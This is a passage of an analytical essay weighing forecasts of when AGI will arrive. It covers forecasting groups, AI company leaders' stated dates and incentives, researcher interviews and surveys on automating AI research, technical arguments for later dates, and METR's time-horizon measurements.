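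Betting markets add little evidence. In January 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, according to TechBullion (2026). Sarma and colleagues warn that few people want to tie up money for years in such a bet, so anyone with enough capital and an interest in making AGI seem more or less likely could manipulate the price.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. In January 2023, eight of them estimated when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. This criterion resembles one part of Metaculus's harder test, though the group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition.

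On average, Samotsvety's forecasters (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their median years averaged 2041, but two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raised that average. The other six ranged from 2034 to 2039, and the middle of the eight answers was 2038. Two members never reached 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI altogether, so the group's average year for a 90% chance, 2164, excludes them.

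The group had previously given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. It attributed the change partly to using the latest AI systems and partly to relying less on general rules such as Laplace's law. Under this rule, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Counting every year since 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI gives 67 failures by 2023, which implies a 23% chance of success within 20 years and a median around 2091. The rule uses no information about AI except how long people have been trying to build AGI, so the forecasters moved towards thinking through likely progress year by year.

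TechBullion reports that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their estimates in January 2026. It compares their results with the same 32% estimate, so it has probably misdated the 2023 forecast. If so, the figures predate most of the progress that led other forecasters to revise their dates. The figures are also not fully independent of other forecasts, since Lifland was one of Samotsvety's leaders.

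### What a good record is worth

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many settled questions, and Metaculus has enough to show strong calibration overall. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that closed within 12 months. These records are good evidence that both can assign sensible probabilities to near-term events.

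In an AI Digest survey, 413 people forecast AI benchmark results, company revenue and other measures for 2025. Kokotajlo, who then expected AGI within a few years, ranked 41st, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). That is a good result for one year and counts against dismissing him as a careless optimist. It is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2030, because someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much remains to be done after that.

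The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a shorter record. On one benchmark, AI reached the range the panel expected for the end of 2026 before the eighth round closed. That is some reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but here too it is hard to infer from a benchmark how AI will do in every non-physical occupation.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of discussion. Forecasters with strong records also disagree with each other about when AGI will arrive, which suggests that a strong record isn't enough to settle such questions. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Samotsvety, using a similar test a few months later, gave 31% by 2030.

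AGI's arrival would not settle which forecasters were better either. If it came by the end of 2030, the result would favour a forecaster who had given that a 30% chance over one who had given it 10% by only three to one, a difference that luck could easily produce.

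## What the AI companies have said

Leaders of AI companies give dates for AGI in essays, interviews, government filings and livestreams. They usually give no probability and often define AGI loosely, so their forecasts rarely take the form that panels ask for.

The companies' dates are also different kinds of claims. Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts AGI by 2030. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is an engineering target, and managers may set a target earlier than the date they think most likely. Amodei of Anthropic makes a conditional extrapolation, writing that powerful AI is likely if current trends last another year or two. News reports tend to present all three as forecasts of AGI.

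### Anthropic: from "could" to "will"

Anthropic's most formal statement is its reply of 6 March 2025 to a White House request for advice on AI policy. Anthropic (2025) wrote that, on current research trajectories, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It gave powerful AI four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
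- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In the filing, "as soon as" makes late 2026 the early end of a range. The filing also makes a firmer claim with a later deadline: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A reporter could therefore cite the filing for late 2026 as a possible date or for January 2029 as a confident deadline.

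In its less cautious web summary of the filing, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the view to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026". Someone who gives powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027 can honestly write that it "could" come by then, but should write "we expect" only if they think it more likely than not.

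Press reports differed in the same way on Amodei's next major statement, *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay on the risks of powerful AI published in January 2026. According to Semafor, he argued that such AI "could be two years away", judging by current improvements. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, and called this possibly his most explicit prediction yet. Both versions point to January 2028 at the latest, but only Fortune's is a firm forecast. According to Fortune, Amodei expects AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because he thinks widespread use will lag behind ability.

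By June 2026 Amodei had openly made his forecast conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely "if these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are measured relationships between the computing power used to build a model and how well it performs. Counting from June 2026, a year or two means mid-2027 to mid-2028, but the forecast allows for the trend to stop, or to continue without producing powerful AI. A reader who gives the trend a 70% chance of lasting two years, and takes "likely" to mean 70%, gets a 49% chance of powerful AI by this route (0.7 × 0.7). The argument also has a gap, because a scaling law can predict a model's test results without showing which result would match a Nobel Prize winner.

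Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, a secondary summary of remarks by company leaders, reports that Amodei is 90% confident AI will match human cognition within ten years and has a "hunch" it could take only one or two. If the summary is accurate, his high confidence applies to the mid-2030s, and the dates that made headlines are closer to a guess. Even his longer forecast is far from that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who give their version of AGI less than a 20% chance by 2035.

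### Clark's 60%

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives clearer probabilities than Amodei, but for a different event. In May 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he gave a 60% or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He defined this as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gave a 30% chance for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026.

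If the 30% covers the whole period up to the end of 2027, another 30 percentage points fall in 2028. The probability then passes 50% two-thirds of the way through 2028, which puts Clark's median at about August. If it has not happened before 2028, the chance of it happening that year is 43% (30% divided by 70%).

Clark predicts a system that could plausibly build its successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) restated the prediction as an AI model "fully training its successor", which sounds as if a company must actually have done this for the prediction to come true. A company might well have the ability for some time before using it on an expensive leading model. Clark expects a demonstration on a smaller, less capable model first, within a year or two.

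Clark argues that most AI research is engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. They only occasionally have an idea that changes the field. AI already does much of this engineering, so he thinks it could keep improving itself without original ideas, though more slowly than with them.

His evidence includes a test in which AI must reproduce the results of published papers from their code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In a test closer to a company researcher's job, AI systems trained small models to do better on various benchmarks and scored only 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had produced.

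Clark's main doubt is about creativity. In one of his examples, mathematicians tried a Google model on around 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they tentatively judged to be of some wider interest. He says he doesn't expect fully automated research in 2027 because models have not produced major original insights.

He also thinks that failure to reach the milestone by the end of 2028 would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods, which people would have to invent ways to overcome. Such inventions could take many years, so his remaining 40% shouldn't be read as a short delay into 2029.

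### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI announced on a livestream in late October 2025 that it plans to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information attributes the more exact date of March 2028 to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and calls the dates a "very specific prediction".

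OpenAI describes the dates as goals. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company wrote that, by its own measurements, it had reached its intern goal. It reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but gave no probability of success.

The planned researcher would "work under human supervision", so OpenAI could meet its target without reaching Clark's milestone, which involves no people. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Its staff still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

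The target is good evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do but weaker evidence of when it will succeed, because a target can motivate staff and attract recruits even if the people who set it expect to miss it. The date also depends on OpenAI's choices, since the company promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe and had already paused some training that summer.

Altman's personal statements are vaguer. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. A month later, according to Fortune's 2025 report, he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", again without a date.

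Altman was more specific at a summit in India in February 2026. NDTV reports that he thought AI could reach superintelligence within two years, and presents this as a forecast that AGI could arrive as early as 2028. NDTV treats superintelligence and "true AGI-level capabilities" as the same thing. If Altman meant something beyond AGI, he was saying that AI could pass AGI before 2028.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

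In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, NDTV reports. He pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which he said were "really happening now" and would be much more useful in another year. He gave no probability in the reported remarks. His date is about two years later than Amodei's and at least five years before 2035.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2009 given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to Frontier Voices. He describes several stages, including "minimal AGI", which can reliably do the thinking that ordinary people do every day, and "full AGI", which has the range of a genius across many fields. If his forecast is for minimal AGI, it is a much more modest claim than Amodei's, whose description of powerful AI is closer to full AGI.

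Keeping the estimate at 50% for so long also implies that Legg changed his mind. As with the Metaculus forecasts, the passing of years without AGI should by itself have made 2028 look less likely, so he must have seen enough progress since 2009 to make up for the lost time.

Elon Musk of xAI has repeatedly changed his predicted date. According to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, another secondary list, he predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, then in November 2024 that AGI would come by 2026.

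### How the dates moved

According to FutureSearch, Amodei was among the forecasters whose dates moved later during 2025. FutureSearch compares forecasts using one definition, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledges that some forecasters' own definitions fit this only loosely. The company leaders' own statements show how much their dates and wording changed. Hassabis's 2023 estimate comes from Inhumain.

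| Speaker | When stated | Estimate | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2023 | Two to three years | 2025–2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | "2026 or 2027" | 2026–2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Within two years | By January 2028 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | One or two more years of scaling | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Altman, on superintelligence | September 2024 | "A few thousand days" | About 2030–2032 |
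| Altman, on superintelligence | February 2026 | Within two years | By February 2028 |
| Hassabis | 2023 | Five to ten years | 2028–2033 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | 2029–2030 |

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the late end of Amodei's range for powerful AI moved from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028. That is a slip of about six months over 17 months, so by his reckoning powerful AI came closer. His 2023 estimate, given on Patel's podcast, isn't comparable with these because it was for a model that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, a much lower bar than a country of geniuses. Grouping it with the later estimates makes his date seem to be always two or three years away.

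For some events, it can be reasonable to keep predicting a date the same number of years away. If something has a 29% chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before, the median wait is always about two years, because the chance of it not happening in two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or roughly 50%. Amodei can't use that defence, since he argues from a trend that is approaching a threshold. For each year the trend continues, the time left until his predicted date should shrink by about a year.

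Hassabis has changed his mind least. The middle of his 2023 range was about 2030, close to the date he gave three years later. The exception was in early 2025, when he estimated three to five years and then, two months later, five to ten. He may have had different definitions in mind, or he may not intend such ranges to be exact. A change of a year or two in a leader's interview estimates is therefore poor evidence of a change in outlook.

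Altman's date moved at least two years earlier, if he meant the same thing by superintelligence each time. The companies' dates have therefore not all moved in the same direction, and they don't all fall in 2027 or 2028. Frontier Voices puts the range for the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 2027 to 2035, with most estimates near the early end. The late end, 2035, is the date usually attributed to outside researchers.

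### What insiders can see

Company leaders may predict earlier dates because they know more. They see new models before the public does and can watch how much AI helps their own researchers. For example, OpenAI was running experiments with its Astra model by July 2026, but customers first received it in September.

A few months' advance knowledge doesn't explain a gap of seven years or more. Someone who sees each model six months early but assumes the same rate of progress as everyone else should expect AGI at the same time as they do. At most, seeing models early might correct an outsider's estimate of current ability by about six months. Private knowledge would justify a date years earlier only if it showed that progress is speeding up.

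In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures about this, but outsiders cannot easily check them, so the companies do have an advantage over outsiders here. This advantage can't explain the early dates that Amodei gave in 2024 and 2025, however, because he places the speed-up in 2026.

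Clark wrote that he based his forecast primarily on public information, such as research papers and products already on sale. An outside researcher could look at the same evidence and disagree with him only about how to interpret it. Legg had reached his estimate by 2009, the year before he helped found DeepMind, so he could not have based it on the company's unreleased models.

The companies also spend as though they expect rapid progress. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power. Spending on this scale suggests that the companies' optimism is sincere. But it is stronger evidence that they expect demand for AI than that they expect AGI by a particular date, because data centres could earn back their cost if AI became very useful without reaching AGI.

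### What the companies stand to gain

Early dates can also help a company raise money, recruit staff and influence policy. Fortune reported in 2025 that many researchers see the leaders' claims as marketing spin. By June 2026, Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the necessary documents, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. It is easier to sell a company at such prices if it seems to be two years, rather than twenty, from replacing most intellectual work.

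In its 2025 filing, Anthropic used the expected arrival of powerful AI to argue for 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for the industry by 2027, wider government use of AI and tighter limits on chip exports to China. The first two would help Anthropic commercially. Its requests were not all self-serving, though, because it also argued for government testing of powerful models, which could delay its work and cost it money.

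Clark has been open about wanting to influence lawmakers. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he said the best approach is to "give people a sense of what's coming". Anthropic wanted lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they heard about it from others. That gives the company a reason to publicise an early date, but someone who sincerely believed in the date would also publicise it.

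Commercial interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because company leaders have also called for limits on their own work. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and Hassabis calling the essay a step "towards the right path forward". Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India.

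The appeal can still be read as self-interested. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people saw Amodei's essay as a "marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's share sale, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough. A company that warns its product is improving too fast is also telling investors that the product is improving quickly. A slowdown that applies to every company also protects those in the lead, which Alberto thinks are Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

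Asking for a slower pace may even help a company hire. Amodei wrote on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The next day, Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), but argued for many years of slowdown. Lifland's group has no AI model to sell, so his agreement that a slowdown is needed is harder to explain as marketing.

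Actions that sacrifice revenue or progress would be better evidence of sincerity than words. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but this is his own account. Anthropic's September commitment to give independent evaluators access like that of employees does not by itself slow anything down. OpenAI did restrict work on Astra in August 2026, and the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. But its researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

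Comparing the companies is also inconclusive. Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI depend more on outside investors. Hassabis, who has the least need to impress investors, gives a later date than Amodei, Altman or Musk, which fits the commercial explanation. But Legg, who also works for Google, gives 2028. He held that view before he had a company to promote, which suggests that some people founded AI companies because they already expected AGI soon.

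A company leader's early date for AGI is weaker evidence the more likely the leader would be to give it even if AGI were further off. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, and that a leader would name that year with 90% probability if AGI were that close and 60% if it were not. Hearing the leader name 2028 should then raise the 20% only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If the leader would name it only 10% of the time when AGI was further off, the same statement should raise the chance to 69%. The evidence on incentives suggests that most company statements are closer to the first case, because a leader with money to raise could be expected to sound optimistic whether or not AGI was close.

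Because the leaders support a slower pace, their forecasts will also be harder to judge. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If he succeeds, powerful AI could arrive in 2029 or 2030 even if his estimate of mid-2027 to mid-2028 would have been correct without a slowdown.

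## Why university and company researchers disagree

Company leaders may gain from naming early dates, so their scientists' anonymous views are a useful check. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether AI could automate AI research, and whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last. They did not ask for AGI dates, but many of the earliest forecasts depend on AI research being automated.

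### The interviews

The team invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five worked at nonprofits, a start-up or large technology companies outside the frontier group.

Academics and company scientists expected similar first steps. Seventeen participants described AI that begins by helping programmers and gradually becomes able to do research on its own. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be, and the split was more between the frontier companies and everyone else than between business and universities. Most frontier-company scientists saw a clear path through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. Former company scientists had mixed views,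 while participants from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles.

One company scientist argued that a model very good at coding is already almost very good at machine-learning research. Models had recently become able to rank their own answers, the scientist said, and once they did this well enough, human working time would no longer limit progress. The scientist planned around measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which suggested that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take a person 40 hours after five more doublings, or 20 months, in about spring 2027. Someone could accept that date and still doubt that completing 40-hour tasks is enough to automate research.

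A professor also saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. In the professor's view, much of AI research is a search through design choices, and AI with enough computing power could carry out that search and learn from the results.

A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, similarly distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Two thought that AI could easily generate ideas and that the hard part was rejecting the bad ones.

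Eleven participants also discussed computing power as a constraint, though some considered it an engineering problem that more investment would solve. Five, including a company scientist who saw no other likely limit, named data as a constraint. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how fast and how difficult this would be. Even the sceptical PhD student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within one or two years.

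The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight from related conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. The academics were therefore unusually likely to have thought about self-improving AI. A typical professor might be more sceptical or have no opinion, so the study may understate the gap.

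The study included seven current company scientists and nine academics, so two or three different participants could also have changed the pattern. Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort participants' views for the study's charts, including the chart of who saw a clear path. One researcher devised the categories for the rest of the analysis, and the team did not test whether a second researcher would have sorted the answers the same way.

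### The AAAI survey

A much larger survey is the usual evidence that academics doubt the companies' methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly at universities and 19% worked in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

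The question covered current AI approaches in general, though Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the result as a verdict on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip at least some topics. For instance, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body.

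The result is weak evidence about dates because respondents were judging only one route to AGI. Someone who thinks scaling will fail might expect researchers to find the idea that AGI still needs in three years or fifty.

AI companies have also changed their methods since the survey. In 2024, scaling mostly meant training larger models on more data with more computing power. Companies still do this, but they now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. They also let models reason for longer before answering and give them tools such as web browsers. Early versions of these methods existed when AAAI collected its answers, but much of their success came later. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of that year, AI had come close to a perfect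 score on the paper-reproduction test that Clark cites.

By November 2026, academics were describing a different situation. Vincent Conitzer, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who served on the panel behind the AAAI report, reviewed the evidence on self-improving AI in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't manage soon.

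Whether the 76% were wrong depends on what counts as a current approach. If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are forms of scaling, the majority underestimated how far scaling could go, although it may still stop short of AGI. If those techniques count as new methods, the majority may have been right that something was missing, but researchers supplied at least part of it within a year or two. Either way, the survey is weak evidence that AGI will arrive late.

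In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, just over half of the researchers still thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. That is well below the earlier 76%, but the two polls differ too much in wording and sample to show whether opinion changed.

### Technical arguments for later dates

Karpathy and Patel, who both put AGI around 2035, emphasise that AI does not learn on the job. A company trains a model and releases it with its internal settings fixed. An employee may learn from Monday's mistake and do better on Friday, but the model begins each task with the same settings and whatever notes someone supplies. The AAAI panel also listed continuous learning among the gaps in current systems, along with long-term planning and a structured memory of past events. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a model that can write an excellent email but can't follow up on a conversation with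 a colleague if it knows nothing about that conversation.

The strongest reply is that AI may not need to learn the way people do. A model can read detailed notes on earlier work, and a company can train the next version on what the previous one did. This may be enough for AI research, where the code and results are already on a computer. An AI that could automate that research might then find a way to make models learn continuously. The reply is less convincing for jobs that depend on months of practice and unwritten knowledge. Karpathy and Patel's argument is therefore stronger against AGI in 2027 than against an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

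Yann LeCun argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce it (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). LeCun has long held that AI must learn how the physical world behaves, which text conveys poorly. AAAI argues similarly, in its chapter on embodied AI, that writers leave out the common sense they assume their readers share, and that a system that only watches videos doesn't learn how to act. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) goes further and argues that deep neural networks in general are poor candidates for AGI.

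LeCun's remark was about "just" scaling, but companies now also use reinforcement learning, which lets a model act and learn from the consequences, at least inside software. Even if LeCun is right about language models, AGI could still be near, because language models might do enough AI research to discover a better kind of system. His argument matters more for definitions that include physical work, such as HLMI, than for the Forecasting Research Institute's.

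Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, thinks the main problem is that AI remains unreliable outside tests. Reinforcement learning works best where the right answer is indisputable, as in mathematics and much of programming. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in most jobs, people receive conflicting feedback and can often do a task well in several ways. Small error rates also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

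The best reply uses the same arithmetic. If the model's success rate rises to 99.9% per step, it finishes the task 90% of the time, and the longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that users would barely notice in a short exchange can make much longer projects possible, and a model that catches its own mistakes will do better still. AI is also strongest at coding and mathematics, the skills that AI research needs most.

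The reply doesn't fully answer Marcus, because research is less orderly than a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI-assisted research as mixed. AI does better than people on some tests of research engineering, but real researchers have to work with vague goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model.

Shortages of data, power and chips could slow progress even if the methods work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, roughly the same leap as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Beyond that, a single computing cluster might cost $1 trillion, probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. Automated researchers would not remove this constraint, because they would need chips for their experiments. One study she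 describes found that the largest improvements in algorithms had depended on larger computers.

These limits do little to rule out 2027 or 2028, because on her account they start to take effect around 2030. Automated researchers might also find ways to learn more from each experiment, and Conitzer suggests that a few key improvements in algorithms could be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself. If growth in computing power does slow, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year should fall after 2030. The argument therefore supports forecasting a substantial chance of AGI before 2030 and a lower yearly chance for many years afterwards, with no particular reason to expect it in 2035.

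### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Field and colleagues asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. They also quote a stricter definition, which requires AI able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Today's coding assistants arguably meet the first definition but not the second. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on recursive self-improvement, which soon found it had to clarify the term. He thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun if the term includes a process in which people still do some of the steps.

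Company scientists also see evidence that outsiders don't. A former company scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. To find out what an ordinary user could learn, Conitzer asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, then tested various improvements. The resulting model was poor, as he expected given his limited computing power. The trial showed that AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but he could not tell what a company's unreleased model would achieve with far more resources.

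This gap may widen, because half of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected public release. But inside knowledge is at most part of the explanation, since much of the history that impressed the former company scientist was public, and an academic could also have seen the old objections proved wrong.

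The disagreement over whether AI can automate AI research is harder to resolve. Two people can agree on what AGI means and what today's models can do, yet give dates decades apart because only one of them expects AI to speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave only an 18% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, even assuming that it outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who expects automated research to lead naturally to an intelligence explosion would probably give a much higher figure. Researchers can make such assumptions explicit in mathematical models of the feedback loop, but they have limited evidence for choosing between them.

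More evidence could narrow this dispute, because participants said what would change their minds. The sceptical PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model. A nonprofit researcher wanted direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work inside frontier companies, and would also be impressed by an AI that trained a seven-billion-parameter model almost unaided, even if it could not do so reliably. Conitzer's trial was a much smaller version of this.

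Professional habits also affect how people interpret such evidence. Conitzer traces academic caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised far more than they delivered. Academics responded by emphasising rigorous results and avoiding predictions. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, he found that technology companies' staff, academics and futurists formed three fairly distinct groups. The futurists discussed when an intelligence explosion would happen, while academics such as Conitzer disliked such speculation.

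AAAI gives a similar history and adds that many machine-learning researchers once avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". Conitzer was on the panel and the chapter cites his earlier writing, so this is not independent confirmation. The interviews provide separate support. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge, and a PhD student thought that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company scientists said their leaders encouraged such discussions.

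Companies have their own biases, including a commercial incentive to sound optimistic and a tendency to attract optimists. In Barfield's report for AFP, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University said that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company trying to make them work. If so, company scientists might expect AGI sooner than academics even if working at a company didn't change anyone's opinion. The agreement among company scientists would then be weaker evidence for an early arrival than it seems.

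Caution served academic researchers well when methods fell short of their hopes. But Conitzer observes that some approaches have recently worked much better than expected. A researcher who learned from the AI winters to distrust ambitious claims could now be too slow to accept good evidence. This is a reason to examine each of the academics' arguments for later dates rather than assume that the more cautious group is more accurate.

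### Researchers who break the pattern

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, are the best-known academics with short timelines. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, both reduced their estimates from many decades to "as little as five years" after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Five years from then is late 2027, within the range usually attributed to the companies. But "as little as" describes the early end of a range, so neither man was necessarily predicting AGI by 2027. Hinton also worked for Google until 2023, so he is an imperfect example of someone outside the companies.

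Academics who warn about AI's dangers do not necessarily endorse the companies' methods. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Yet in 2025 he told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since shortly after GPT-4. To be concerned about AGI, a researcher need only believe that it is possible and that preparing for it will take a long time.

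Some sceptics have worked in industry. LeCun was at Meta when he rejected the idea of reaching human-level AI by scaling language models, and Karpathy helped found OpenAI. One current frontier-company scientist told Field and colleagues that self-improvement was already happening gradually and would not begin suddenly. A professor from China said the country's AI companies focused on applications and making money and had little interest in an intelligence explosion. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that Silicon Valley's culture may matter more than working for a company.

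The groups have also become harder to tell apart since the 2017 meeting. Conitzer writes that academics are still somewhat more cautious about the future, but that some now say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, though they seem to carry on with their lives as before.

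## Extending measured trends

Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive without settling the dispute over what AI lacks. If AI's measured abilities are growing steadily, they can extend the trend to a date. Alexander partly bases his probability of AGI by 2027 on such a trend, and one of the company scientists interviewed planned around the same measurements.

The measured trends come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

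### How METR measures a time horizon

The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of about 30. A computer can score every task.

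METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

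p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

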